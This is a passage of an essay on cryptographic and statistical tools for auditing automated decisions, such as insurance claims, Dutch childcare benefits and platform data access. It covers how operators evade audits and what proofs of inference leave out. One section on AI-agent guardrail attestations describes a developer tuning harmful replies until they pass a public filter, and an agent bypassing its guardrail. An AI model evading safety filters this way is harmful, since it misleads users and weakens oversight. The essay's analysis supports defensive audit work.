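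Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, told Reuters that this was not misleading because the deleted ads disappeared from the platforms too. He also said that user reports of scams had halved in a year. The deletions did remove real scams, but they made the regulators' searches a poor measure of how many remained. If 10,000 scam ads were running and the regulators' searches found 500, deleting those 500 would leave 95% of the scams running, but the same searches would find none. ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026) reported that on 3 December 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not done enough about such ads. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, which concern the ads and not the searches.

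### Two answers out of 400

An operator may need to change very few answers. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) calculated the minimum number for a test that compares approval rates between two groups.

Suppose the regulator sends an insurer 400 claims, half from men and half from women, and tolerates a gap of 5 percentage points. The insurer's model approves 160 of the men's claims (80%) and 148 of the women's (74%), so it should fail. If the insurer reports two of the women's refusals as approvals, the women's rate becomes 75% and the insurer passes. In general, it has to change at least

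*m* ≥ (|*d*| − ε) × *n*ₘᵢₙ

answers, where *d* is the gap on the audit set, ε is the tolerance and *n*ₘᵢₙ is the number of cases from the smaller group. Here that is 0.01 × 200 = 2. If only 40 of the 400 claims came from women, one change would be enough.

To catch this, the regulator can include control queries, for which it already knows the service's usual answer. An operator that changes one of those answers gives itself away. The chance of catching it is

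P = 1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)ᵏ,

where *n* is the number of queries, *m* the number of changed answers, *k* the number of controls, and *q* the chance that the operator cannot tell a control from any other query. With two changes in 400 answers and 50 controls that nobody can recognise, this gives 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or about 22%. If the operator can spot one control in five, it falls to 18%. For a 99% chance, the regulator would need to know the usual answers to about 360 of its 400 questions.

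### Reading a table without revealing which entry

Godinot and colleagues' remedy is to stop the operator from learning which questions count. They use private information retrieval, a method of reading one entry in somebody else's database without revealing which one. Benny Chor and colleagues introduced it in the 1990s. Many current versions use homomorphic encryption, and the small scheme with the secret key 101, in which an odd remainder means 1 and an even one means 0, is enough to show how it works:

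1. The insurer has a table of four answers: 0, 1, 1, 0, where 1 means approval.
2. The regulator wants the second answer, so it encrypts the list 0, 1, 0, 0. The encrypted numbers are 305, 510, 610 and 208.
3. The insurer multiplies each encrypted number by the answer in the same position and adds the results: 510 + 610 = 1,120.
4. The regulator divides by 101 and gets a remainder of 9. That is odd, so the second answer is 1.

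If the second answer had been 0, the total would have been 610, which leaves an even remainder of 4. The insurer cannot tell which of the four encrypted numbers hides the 1, so it does not know which answer the regulator read. It also has to include every entry in the calculation, because it could skip an entry only if it knew the regulator did not want it.

The insurer could still cheat by using a different table in step 3. VeriSimplePIR, a scheme that Leo de Castro and Keewoo Lee published in 2024, prevents this by having the operator first send a short digest that fixes the table, much like a commitment. The reader can then check later replies against the digest.

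### Hiding the audit set in a larger one

Godinot and colleagues built an audit protocol, R²esPIR, around that scheme:

1. The regulator and the insurer agree on a large candidate set of claims. Either side can propose cases, and they can add or remove some until the set represents the insurer's customers.
2. The insurer runs its model on every candidate, puts the answers in a table and sends the regulator the digest.
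3. The regulator draws its audit set at random from the candidates, adds its controls, and retrieves only those answers.
4. It calculates the approval gap and compares the control answers with the ones it already had.

The insurer has to settle all its answers in advance and never learns which ones the regulator used. It does not have to convert or retrain its model, and retrieval takes very little computing. With a table of 128 kibibytes, enough for about a million yes-or-no answers, each retrieval took 1.1 milliseconds and used 8 kibibytes of data, so 400 retrievals would take less than half a second. With a table of 8 gibibytes, each retrieval took 3.6 seconds. These times exclude preparation, including running the model on every candidate.

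Godinot and colleagues say the insurer reveals no more than it would in an ordinary audit. That seems too strong, because private information retrieval normally protects only the reader, which here is the regulator. In the version they describe, the insurer's reply covers a whole column of the table, so the regulator could read more answers than it needs. To protect its model from copying, an insurer would need a variant that also limits what the regulator can read.

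### How much harder cheating becomes

The main theorem gives a number of changes that is enough for the operator to pass with probability at least 1 − δ:

*m* = (|*d*| − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ) / *n*ₘᵢₙ)) × *N*ₘᵢₙ, rounded up.

Here *d* is the gap across all candidates and *N*ₘᵢₙ is the number of candidates from the smaller group. The square root is a safety margin derived from Hoeffding's inequality. The operator doesn't know which cases the regulator will draw, so it has to bring the gap well below the tolerance to be confident of passing.

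Suppose the same insurer has 2,000 candidates, half of them women, and an audit set of 400. A 95% chance of passing requires a margin of 21 points, but the tolerance is only 5, so the insurer could not reach 95% even by removing the gap altogether. Removing the gap would take 60 changes, or 3% of the candidates. The insurer would then pass the fairness test about 85% of the time, but 50 controls would catch it 78% of the time.

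But the insurer might accept a lower chance of passing. If it changed only ten answers, the gap across the candidates would be exactly 5 points, and the insurer would pass about half the time. Ten answers in 2,000 is the same share as two in 400, so the controls would reveal the changes only 22% of the time, as before. If the insurer changed no answers, it would still pass about 40% of the time, because a sample of 400 is too small to reliably distinguish a gap of 6 points from one of 5.

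The extra protection therefore comes from the operator's uncertainty about the draw. This protection shrinks as the audit set grows, because chance affects a large sample less. A regulator that wants a 99% chance of catching changes to 0.5% of the answers needs about 919 controls, whether or not it hides its questions.

Godinot and colleagues trained models on three public datasets, covering credit card defaults, criminal reoffending (the COMPAS data) and hate speech. They then calculated what an operator would have to do to hide half of its gap. The audit set was half the size of the candidate set. The table shows four of the seven comparisons, each with 50 controls.

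| Data and groups compared | True gap | Changes, ordinary audit | Changes, R²esPIR | Caught, ordinary audit | Caught, R²esPIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 16.4 points | 39 | 156 | 67.9% | 90.0% |
| COMPAS, gender | 14.8 points | 20 | 79 | 44.0% | 68.4% |
| Credit cards, gender | 2.8 points | 38 | 152 | 20.2% | 36.4% |
| Hate speech, language | 0.8 points | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The chance of detection roughly doubled in most cases because the researchers assumed that the operator would remove its whole gap instead of half of it. They assumed this because the safety margin was out of reach in all seven comparisons. An operator willing to gamble would change fewer answers. In the hate speech data, the smaller group made up only 8% of the candidates, and even the hidden audit almost never caught the operator.

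Godinot and colleagues set no minimum size for the candidate set. They used one twice the size of the audit set in their experiments and one five times the size in a worked example. A larger set forces the operator to change more answers but not a larger share of them, and the controls detect the share. A larger set does make the draw less predictable. Under a refined formula in their appendix, a candidate set twice the size of the audit set gives about 71% of the full safety margin, five times gives 89%, and ten times gives 95%. Five to ten times is probably enough. Beyond that, the regulator would do better to balance the groups and make sure the candidates resemble real customers.

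### A second model for the regulator

The insurer still knows that an audit is under way and has the full list of candidates, so it could answer all of them with a second, fairer model and keep using the harsher one for customers. The digest would still be valid and the private retrieval would still work. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, warn that an auditor with only one source of answers cannot detect this. They propose comparing the official audit interface with an independent source. The two need not match exactly, as long as the auditor can estimate how often they should differ.

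Control queries can serve as that independent source. If the two models disagree on 5% of claims, 50 controls have a 92% chance of detecting the second model. But this works only if the reference answers come from the service that customers use. Godinot and colleagues suggest that paid workers could also label the controls, but those labels give the correct answer, which may differ from the model's answer. One of their credit card models was right 82% of the time, so an honest operator using it would give about nine answers that looked like tampering among 50 correctly labelled controls.

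An auditor can allow for honest mistakes by raising an alarm only when the service's answers differ from the auditor's own labelled data by more than a set amount. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) proved that the data must stay secret for this approach to work, because an operator that knows the data and the threshold can always choose answers that look both fair and honest. Even if the data stay secret, an operator can make changes that fall below the threshold.

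Regulators usually have to announce an audit in advance, so the insurer could switch every customer to the fairer model for a few weeks and then switch back. Reference answers from those weeks would match perfectly. The regulator needs decisions from before the announcement or from well after the audit. The insurer has to answer with the version of the model that made those decisions, because otherwise a legitimate update would look like cheating.

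Collecting reference answers can also reveal which candidates are controls. If the regulator submits a few test claims through the public service, the insurer can search its records for candidates it has seen before and answer those truthfully. The search would not help if every candidate were a real past claim, because any customer might have shown the regulator her decision.

Giving each customer a proof of inference tied to the same commitment as the audit answers would directly rule out a second model. Godinot and colleagues mention that the operator could instead run a committed model on encrypted questions and prove that it did so correctly. The regulator could then ask anything without agreeing on a list of questions first, but the computation would be far slower.

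Private retrieval also does not stop an operator from guessing the questions. Meta's keyword lists were "meant to mimic what regulators may search for", according to one of the documents. Even if the regulators had hidden their searches, Meta could have cleaned up the results for obvious terms such as "guaranteed profit".

### Undercover accounts and donated decisions

Auditors can pose as ordinary users instead of identifying themselves. *Empire Amplifier* (2026) studied YouTube's recommendations in Kyrgyzstan using automated browsers on machines in the country. The browsers were set to the Kyrgyz language and programmed to search, click on recommendations and watch videos. The study used each simulated viewer only once, so that earlier viewing could not affect later results. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) assigns this work to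 AI agents.

Undercover accounts can also test the data that a company gives to researchers. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that neither TikTok nor Meta was giving researchers adequate access to public data (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). For *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) ran one account on TikTok and one on Instagram around elections in Germany and the United States, recorded over 4,000 recommended posts, and looked for the same posts in the companies' official research tools. They could retrieve about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts. For much of that period, Meta limited full access to posts from accounts with at least 25,000 followers. It has since lowered the minimum to 100, which would exclude only 2.5% of the recorded Instagram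 posts.

*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) points out that simulated users' behaviour is often artificial and less varied than real people's, and finds that audits using them are hard to reproduce and soon out of date. These audits are also easier to run on services that anyone can join. To test an insurer, an undercover auditor would need a policy, an identity and medical records, and filing an invented claim could be fraud.

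Organisations that already hold real cases, such as hospitals and employers, could each submit some and pool the results. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which these auditors share only counts of cases and positive decisions. Some auditors, however, may secretly work for the operator. In one test, 20 honest auditors examined a model that flagged toxic comments and had a true fairness gap of 23 points. Two dishonest auditors made it look fair by sending invented counts. To prevent this, the method collects counts over many rounds and gives less weight to auditors whose figures are inconsistent with their earlier ones. Even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest, no moderately or very unfair model passed, though nearly fair models remained harder to judge. The method assumes that the operator cannot tell the auditors'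 queries from ordinary ones.

Customers can also donate the decisions they received. These decisions come from real use, but the donors are not a random sample. If an insurer refuses 10% of claims, and refused customers are five times as likely to donate, 36% of the donated decisions will be refusals. Donors may also no longer have everything they saw. Bekavac and Mayer note that posts can disappear before anyone collects them, whereas their undercover accounts saved each post as it appeared.

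Donated decisions are more useful as controls for a hidden audit than as a measure of approval rates. The regulator only has to check whether the insurer's answer in the audit matches the one the customer received, so a skewed sample does less harm and can even help. In the example with 2,000 candidates, the model refused 260 women. If the insurer reported ten of those refusals as approvals, the regulator would catch it about 86% of the time with 50 controls drawn from refused women, compared with 22% with 50 drawn from all the candidates. An insurer that expected this could instead report ten approvals of men as refusals, so the regulator would also need donated approvals from men.

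## What a valid proof leaves out

Suppose the regulator persuades the insurer to adopt all of these tools. The insurer proves how it trained its claims model, using a random seed that it did not choose. The regulator certifies the model on a fresh sample, and every customer receives a proof of inference with her decision. The statement behind that last proof has the form

there are weights *w* and a random value ρ such that com = Commit(*w*; ρ) and *y* = *f*(*w*, *x*).

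Here, com is the commitment that the regulator signed, *f* is the structure of the network, *x* is the input and *y* is the output. Soundness guarantees only that this statement is true. The statement doesn't cover whether *x* describes the customer correctly, what the insurer does once it has *y*, or claims that never went through *f*. An insurer that wants to pay out less can change one of those things without invalidating the proof.

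### What the insurer can still change

The insurer decides what its model learns to predict. It could train the model on claims that assessors have marked valid or invalid. Or it could label past refusals by whether they were overturned, so that the model learns to refuse people who seldom appeal. A proof of training on those labels would still be valid. The regulator's accuracy test would detect the problem only if those labels pushed the error rate over the limit. With a limit of 5% and 100,000 claims a year, the insurer can make 5,000 mistakes. If all of them are refusals of valid claims worth $2,000 each, it saves $10 million a year.

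The regulator could write the training objective and the meaning of the labels into the specification, and set a separate limit on how often the insurer refuses valid claims. The insurer would then have to show the regulator its training procedure. The regulator would also need enough independently assessed valid claims to measure how often the insurer refuses them.

Inputs are easier to falsify than calculations. A customer can check the facts she supplied, but the insurer adds others from its own records, such as her past claims. If it enters three earlier claims when she made one, the model will score her on three and the proof will still verify. As with training records, the specification could require whoever recorded each fact to sign it. Hospitals, garages and others would then need signing keys, a common format and a way to cancel stolen keys.

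A diagnosis signed by a hospital can still be wrong. An insurer that holds ten signed documents can also leave out the one that helps the customer, so the specification must list the documents the insurer has to include.

Many models produce a score, and a separate line of code turns the score into a decision. Suppose an insurer refuses claims that score above a threshold, and 3% of claims score above 0.8 while 9% score above 0.6. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.6 triples the refusals without changing the model, so a proof that covers only the score would still be valid. The insurer can easily close this gap by committing to the threshold along with the weights and adding one comparison to the proof. It takes more work if the threshold depends on other people's claims, for example if the insurer investigates the 100 highest-scoring claims each month. The insurer then has to commit to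 every score that month and prove that fewer than 100 are higher than the claimant's.

Some claims get no decision from the model. The insurer might pass them to an investigations team, or keep asking for documents until the customer gives up. The specification therefore has to cover every claim, including these. The insurer would sign a receipt for each claim as it arrived, commit to a rule for routing claims, and account for every receipt by a deadline. Someone would have to follow up on unanswered receipts. Investigators can sign their decisions and reasons, but a proof can't check their judgement because nobody can write it as an equation.

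The list can also include entries that belong to no real applicant. Kroll and colleagues point out that the operator of a visa lottery could add such entries and, if one of them won, give the place to anyone it liked. They say it is technically difficult to prove that no such entries exist, and refer to methods from electronic voting.

The insurer can also choose when to replace its model. Suppose the regulator has certified two models, and one rejects twice as many storm claims as the other. If the insurer switches to the stricter model the morning after a hailstorm, it has still used only certified models. To prevent this, the specification could require the insurer to decide each claim with the version in force on the day of the damage, and the transparency log could record when each version applied. The proof would also need a trustworthy date for the damage. The insurer would need an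 exception for urgent fixes to the model, because otherwise a version with a serious bug would still be used to decide old claims, but that exception would give the insurer back some control over the timing.

Cryptography alone can close only one of these five gaps, the threshold. Closing the others requires hospitals, assessors, customers or officials to act reliably, and the proof depends on their having done so.

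### The same rule for everyone

Kroll and colleagues call for procedural regularity, meaning that the same announced rules govern every case. This requirement concerns how an operator applies a rule, not whether the rule is good. They connect it to the American constitutional principle of due process, under which rules must be general and not aimed at one person.

An operator can prove that it meets this standard while keeping the rule secret. It commits to the rule and to the facts and outcome of each case, then proves in zero knowledge that applying the rule to the facts gives the outcome. A court can later order the operator to open the commitments. If it refuses, Kroll and colleagues suggest that the authorities could punish it and assume the worst about the contents.

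A harmful rule can pass all of these checks. An insurer could commit to refusing every claim from three poor neighbourhoods, apply that rule to everyone, and prove that each refusal followed it. Kroll and colleagues also describe "masking", in which a prejudiced decision-maker makes deliberate discrimination look accidental by choosing inputs that stand in for race or sex, or by skewing the training data.

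A rule that looks general can target one person. If 48 people share a postal code, on average only two of them have a particular sex and birth month. A rule that gives extra weight to that combination of postal code, sex and birth month affects almost nobody besides the target. Kroll and colleagues consider such a rule a breach of procedural regularity. The proof that the operator applied it to everyone would still be valid, so somebody would have to read the rule to find the breach.

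Kroll and colleagues still had good reasons for wanting procedural regularity. It stops officials from doing favours or settling grudges, and it preserves evidence for courts. Legislators often leave a law vague because they cannot agree on the details or foresee every case, and they rely on courts to settle its meaning later. A program needs exact instructions, so without further guidance a programmer decides what the law meant. Kroll and colleagues advise computer scientists to build systems that a court can review afterwards, since following the original specification may not be enough. They suggest that lawmakers state a program's purpose and specify the properties it must have.

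An operator can prove some properties related to fairness. For example, it could calculate each decision a second time with the customer's sex reversed and prove that the result stays the same. This would expose a model that uses sex directly, but not one that counts part-time work against people, even if most part-time workers were women.

### Proving that a safety filter ran

The same limits apply to newer systems. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) is about AI agents, programs that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks with tools such as web search. Developers often add a guardrail, a filter that checks what the agent does or writes and blocks what it classifies as unsafe. People who use somebody else's agent have to trust the developer's claim that the guardrail is on.

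The proposed proof is an attestation. The developer loads a public program containing the guardrail into an enclave. The program then loads the developer's secret agent and runs it with the guardrail in place. The attestation covers the public program, the user's message and the reply, but not the agent.

The researchers, most of whom work at the company Sahara AI, tried this in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with an open-source agent called OpenClaw. Guardrail checks and replies took 25 to 38% longer than outside an enclave. The researchers report an average of 34%, but the four figures they list average 30%. Signing added about a tenth of a second. The enclave needed a machine that costs 19.2 cents an hour, while a typical machine that can run the agent without an enclave costs 1.04 cents. In simulated attacks, the user's check detected every change to the guardrail's code, the reply and the signed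 document.

Jin and colleagues warn against interpreting or advertising a valid proof as proof of safety. In their test, the guardrail Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of the unsafe content, and 41% of what it flagged was safe. Because the guardrail has to be public, a dishonest developer can test harmful replies on a copy until some get through. A financial news agent could then show users a valid proof along with misleading advice. An agent that could run commands inside the enclave might bypass the guardrail, so the researchers suggest letting developers load only written instructions and no executable code.

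Their set-up has another gap. The enclave ran the code that called Llama Guard, but Llama Guard itself ran on an outside service, as did the language model behind the agent. The attestation shows which service the program was written to call. It would have looked the same if that service had substituted a cheaper model. Jin and colleagues leave users to decide whether to trust such services.

They recommend that users demand proofs only for guardrails that count as best practice. They expect researchers to identify these through testing and shared benchmarks. This seems sensible, but it means that a user's safety depends mainly on those tests, since the proof shows only that the developer used a guardrail that did well in them.

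### The Dutch childcare benefits case

The Dutch childcare benefits affair shows how much of a real failure could have been detected with a proof. Around 583,000 Dutch households receive the benefit, which the tax authority's benefits office paid in advance and checked later. From April 2013 to November 2019, the office ran a risk model every month to choose applications for staff to check by hand. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), describes how the model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications. It used a few dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare centre, to give each new application a score between 0 and 1, and staff checked those with the highest scores.

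*Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2022), an analysis the ministry sent to parliament, found that staff had checked about 79,000 people after the model selected them between 2014 and 2019. This figure includes applicants for rent benefit, for which the office also used the model. Disproportionate numbers of those checked were single, had low incomes or did not have Dutch nationality.

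A proof could have exposed one important false statement. In July 2017 the tax authority told the data protection authority that it did not use nationality to select applicants for extra checks. But from March 2016 at the latest until October 2018, the model had an indicator for whether the applicant was Dutch. The head of the benefits office corrected the statement in April 2019. "We were misled several times," the data protection authority's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, said in NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020).

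If the benefits office had committed to its model in 2017, the regulator could have asked for a proof that nationality was not an input, and the office could not have produced one. But the regulator eventually found the nationality indicator without cryptography, by visiting the office and demanding the scorecards that listed how many points each indicator added. Asking for a proof would have revealed it up to 21 months earlier.

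Better records would have helped too. The office had not documented how it trained the model before March 2016, so the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens could not confirm officials' account that they had used the nationality indicator since 2013. An employee had also deleted database searches that counted applicants by nationality, and the regulator could not determine how often the office had run them. A transparency log would have preserved evidence of each model version and each search, provided the software did not let staff work without logging.

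A proof of inference would not have shown where the scores went afterwards, because anyone who has a score can copy it into an email. In December 2021 the government told parliament that the benefits office had not used the model in its investigations of organised fraud, although the data protection authority had described that use in its 2020 report. Four months later, the Ministerie van Financiën admitted that the statement was wrong. Staff had added scores to files for fraud teams, for joint inspections with other agencies and for work on terrorist financing. The accounting firm PwC later found that the use of scores in joint work with other agencies had not directly caused any benefits to be corrected or stopped, according to a Dutch senate document (Eerste Kamer, 2024).

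Other failures were in the rule itself. A proof would have confirmed that the nationality indicator worked as designed, but the regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found the design discriminatory. A French parent registered with a Dutch municipality could have the same right to the benefit as a Dutch parent, yet her nationality raised her risk score. An indicator for lawful residence would have predicted entitlement better. In 2021 the regulator fined the finance minister €2.75 million for this and other unlawful uses of nationality data.

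The 2022 analysis linked a second indicator in the model to nationality, the age of a person's citizen service number, which the office's documents described as a way to determine how long someone had been in the Netherlands. If the office had removed the first indicator and kept this one, it could have proved that nationality was not an input, but the proof would have misled parliament.

A correct score can also mislead people who use it for a purpose outside its specification. The model learned from its training data to recognise incorrect applications, and an application can be incorrect because a parent misread a form. Fraud teams used the same scores and treated a likelihood of error as a sign of fraud. *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of the House of Representatives' inquiry into the affair, concluded that flawed laws had erased the distinction between error and fraud.

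Much of the harm came from what officials and judges did after the model had run. Selection itself delayed payment on new applications, according to an analysis by Dienst Toeslagen, the benefits office. Staff then decided whether the person was entitled to the money. Until the end of 2019, they applied the law so strictly that they could stop a childcare benefit and reclaim it because some information was missing or the parent hadn't paid a small part of her own contribution.

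The inquiry found that the money recovered gave the government an incentive to look for more fraud, even where none existed. Parents who went to court got little help. *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (DutchNews.nl, 2024) reported that the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, kept approving this "all or nothing approach" after its disastrous effects were known. The court apologised in 2021. All of this could have happened even if the office had a valid proof for each of the 79,000 selections.

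### Why a published specification still helps

A defender of these tools could reply that they do good even before anyone checks a proof. An operator has to write a statement down before proving it, and once the statement is public, others can dispute it. Kroll and colleagues expected more exact rules to lead to policy discussions and a closer look at legal standards.

The Dutch case supports this. Parliament asked to see the risk model, and on 26 November 2021 the government published documents about it, including working instructions from 2014 and a 75-page data protection assessment that described the citizen-number indicator. Rijksoverheid's *Kamerbrief over openbaarmaking risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* (2021) lists them. According to the Eerste Kamer document, publication led to further studies, one of which identified the indicator's discriminatory effect within five months.

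By then the office had not run the model in two years. If it had been required to publish its indicators before it started in 2013, critics could have asked about the citizen number while it still mattered to applicants. With publication alone, they would still have had to trust the office that the list was complete, and the office had misinformed its regulator. A proof could have shown that each score used only the published indicators.

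People also need data to contest a specification. The age of a citizen number looks harmless on a list. The ministry found the pattern by comparing the people the model selected with everyone who received the benefit, and outsiders do not have those records. Similarly, the published measurements of Apple's Private Cloud Compute did not help researchers check for bias. A useful specification would therefore also require the operator to publish selection rates for different groups and prove that it calculated them from its actual decisions.

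An individual parent would have needed still more information to contest her score. Even the staff who handled her file could not see which indicators had raised it. The government explained in a December 2021 letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, that a score meant little without the others from that month. The office could have given her the points that each indicator added and the lowest score it selected that month, with a proof that both were correct. She could then have argued that her citizen number should not count against her.

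## Who can require proofs, and whose power they increase

The benefits office had little reason to give a parent evidence that she could use against it, and a private insurer has even less. The insurer that saves $10 million a year by wrongly refusing 5,000 of its 100,000 claims, while staying within its permitted error rate, would withhold proofs mainly because of what a well-written specification would reveal. At 6.4 cents each, the price of one of Solberg's proofs, it could prove all 100,000 decisions for $6,400. Hiding the weights would cost more, but the total would still be tiny compared with $10 million.

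Economists have a standard argument that competition should solve this problem. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981. Suppose that five insurers wrongly refuse 1%, 3%, 5%, 7% and 9% of valid claims, and that customers know these rates but not which insurer has which. Customers assume that a silent insurer has the average rate, 5%, so the best insurer gains by proving its rate. The average of the other four is then 6%, so the 3% insurer gains by proving its rate too. This continues until only the worst insurer is silent, and customers can infer that its rate is 9%.

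The argument works only if customers notice which insurers offer no proof and every insurer proves the same statement. Most people compare insurance by price, and find out how an insurer treats claims only when they make one. An insurer can also prove something flattering but less useful, such as that it uses the same model for everybody. Competition is more likely to work when the buyers are professionals. A hospital or government department can refuse to sign a contract unless the seller commits to its model and supplies proofs in an agreed form. The buyer has the most leverage before it signs, which is also when engineers can most easily build the proofs in.

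Courts can pressure buyers too. The school district in Houston, Texas, used scores from a private company's secret formula to help decide which teachers to dismiss. In 2017 a federal judge, Stephen Smith, let the teachers' constitutional claim go ahead because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. He did not order the company to reveal its formula, reasoning that if a public body's use of a secret formula denies people due process, the remedy is to end that use. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

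That gives companies that sell to public bodies a commercial reason to make their results checkable. A proof would have shown the teachers that the company had calculated their scores correctly, but not that the scores measured good teaching. But the American right to due process restrains only government, so a customer could not use the same argument against a private insurer.

### What the EU's AI Act will require

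The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Their providers must manage risks, document the design and the data, keep automatic logs, allow for human oversight and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. For most of the uses on the Act's list, providers assess their own compliance. Authorities can demand the documents and data, and can ask for source code if other checks are not enough.

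These duties do not apply yet. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, a timeline updated in October 2026, amendments passed that year postponed the rules for listed uses to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. The delay was partly because technical standards were not ready. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the amendments more cosmetic than real and says they only gave Brussels more time.

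The unfinished standards are probably the easiest way to bring proofs into regulation. Under the Act, a provider that follows a published standard is presumed to comply with the matching legal duty. If a standard listed a dated commitment and a proof of inference as one acceptable way to keep records, companies would have a reason to use them, and the Act would not need to change.

Even then, the rules might not cover a private insurer's model for refusing claims. The Act's list includes systems that assess creditworthiness, decide on public benefits, or assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance. It would probably cover the Dutch benefits office's risk model, but it does not mention insurance claims.

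### Platforms, researchers and the case against X

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest online platforms to assess the risks their services create, pay for an independent audit every year, keep a public archive of advertisements and give researchers access to data. The European Commission can also order access to a platform's databases and algorithms. In November 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's recommendations break the Act by leading users into harmful "rabbit holes" (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*).

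In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million over its blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and its treatment of researchers, the first fine under the Act. The following July it accepted X's plan to fix the last two problems (European Commission, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). X promised a better archive, free and faster access for eligible researchers, and terms that no longer forbid them to collect public posts automatically. X has six months to carry out the plan and must then submit an independent audit. The board of national regulators had called the plan insufficient, partly because of the audit.

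X is also asking the EU's General Court to annul the fine. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department applied in September 2026 to support X. The Commission is separately investigating X over its chatbot Grok, which turned photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) asks whether Europe needs more AI rules or should enforce the ones it has. A legal duty to supply proofs would also depend on enforcement, and would do little if a company could spend years contesting the penalty for ignoring it.

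Audits under the Act have been weak so far. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, say that auditors have mostly checked whether procedures exist. The only critical audit report in the first round was about X, which then switched auditors.

Even when researchers can retrieve a post, they receive only part of its information. TikTok sends 186 pieces of information about a post to a user's browser, but only 32 to researchers. For an Instagram post, the figures are 236 and 100. The missing items include labels showing that the platform had moderated a post or reduced its reach, which researchers need to study how the platform behaves. Bekavac and Palmieri want X's auditor to compare what researchers receive with what users see.

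Commitments could make that comparison harder to evade. X could publish a daily Merkle root of every post it had shown, with the accompanying information. Volunteers could check that the posts on their own screens were included, and X could prove that its answers to researchers left nothing out. X would first need to know what it had to include, but the Act does not define "publicly accessible" data, and Meta has changed its own definition three times since it opened its research service.

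Researchers can also request internal data under rules announced in the European Commission's *Commission adopts delegated act on data access under the Digital Services Act* (2025). These requests have only just begun. The Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) describes a meeting with platforms in May 2026 to help launch the first ones.

### Whether the law accepts cryptographic evidence

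Neither Act requires a zero-knowledge proof or an attestation of a model's decisions. The AI Act's preamble mentions cryptographic methods, but for labeling AI-generated content. *Beyond Training* concludes that no regulatory framework yet exists for compelling companies to provide attestation that protects users' privacy.

European law recognises some of the components. Under the EU's regulation on electronic identification, a court may not reject a timestamp merely because it is electronic. If an approved provider issued the timestamp, courts across the EU presume that the date is correct, so an insurer could use such a timestamp to date its commitment. Since 2024 the regulation has included similar rules for electronic ledgers. A zero-knowledge proof has no such status, so a court would probably treat it as technical evidence and rely on experts to explain it.

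A reliable date would also help if somebody later broke the proof system. A proof shown to predate the break would still be good evidence, because nobody could have forged it at the time. This works only if the timestamp itself stays secure, so the keeper of the records would have to renew it with newer cryptography every few years.

### The trade-secret excuse

Companies often resist disclosure by claiming it would destroy a trade secret. Two legal scholars, Kenneth Bamberger and Rebecca Wexler, wrote *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2022) with Ran Canetti, Shafi Goldwasser and Evan Zimmerman. They describe a common legal problem in which someone can prove a fact only by revealing other information they have good reason to protect. Courts and regulators must then choose between accepting the claim unchecked and forcing the disclosure.

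Zero-knowledge proofs can make that choice unnecessary. Suppose a customer asks a court to make the insurer show that the certified model refused her claim. The insurer objects that this would let competitors copy the model. A zero-knowledge proof could show it without revealing the model, which makes the objection much weaker. The court could order the proof, and assume that the certified model was not used if the insurer refused to provide it.

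Some secrecy claims can be refuted without cryptography. Bekavac and Palmieri note that X cited confidentiality against researchers' requests for data while selling equivalent data to anyone for $5,000 a month.

One good objection to relying on proofs in court is that a proof establishes only the statement somebody asked for, whereas an expert who reads the code may find a fault nobody suspected. In 2016 a federal judge ordered New York City's crime laboratory to show a defence expert, Nathan Adams, the source code of its DNA analysis program. Adams found that the program dropped some data from its calculations in ways its users might not know about. The laboratory could have proved that it had run its approved program correctly without revealing this problem.

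Courts also have older ways to protect secrets, such as letting a judge or an expert under a confidentiality order examine them. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an Austrian woman, who had been refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check, was entitled to an explanation of how the check had used her data. If the company says the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the two sides' interests. The judge or regulator can learn much more this way than from a proof, but they could not examine the model afresh for each of 100,000 customers, while proofs could cover them all.

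More worryingly, judges may order less disclosure than before. A judge who would have let an expert read the code might accept a narrow proof instead. Wexler argued in 2018 that companies should have no special privilege to withhold trade secrets in criminal cases. Someone who agrees would want a proof to be the minimum a company must provide, with access to the code still available when a person's liberty is at stake.

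### Fitting proofs into compliance work

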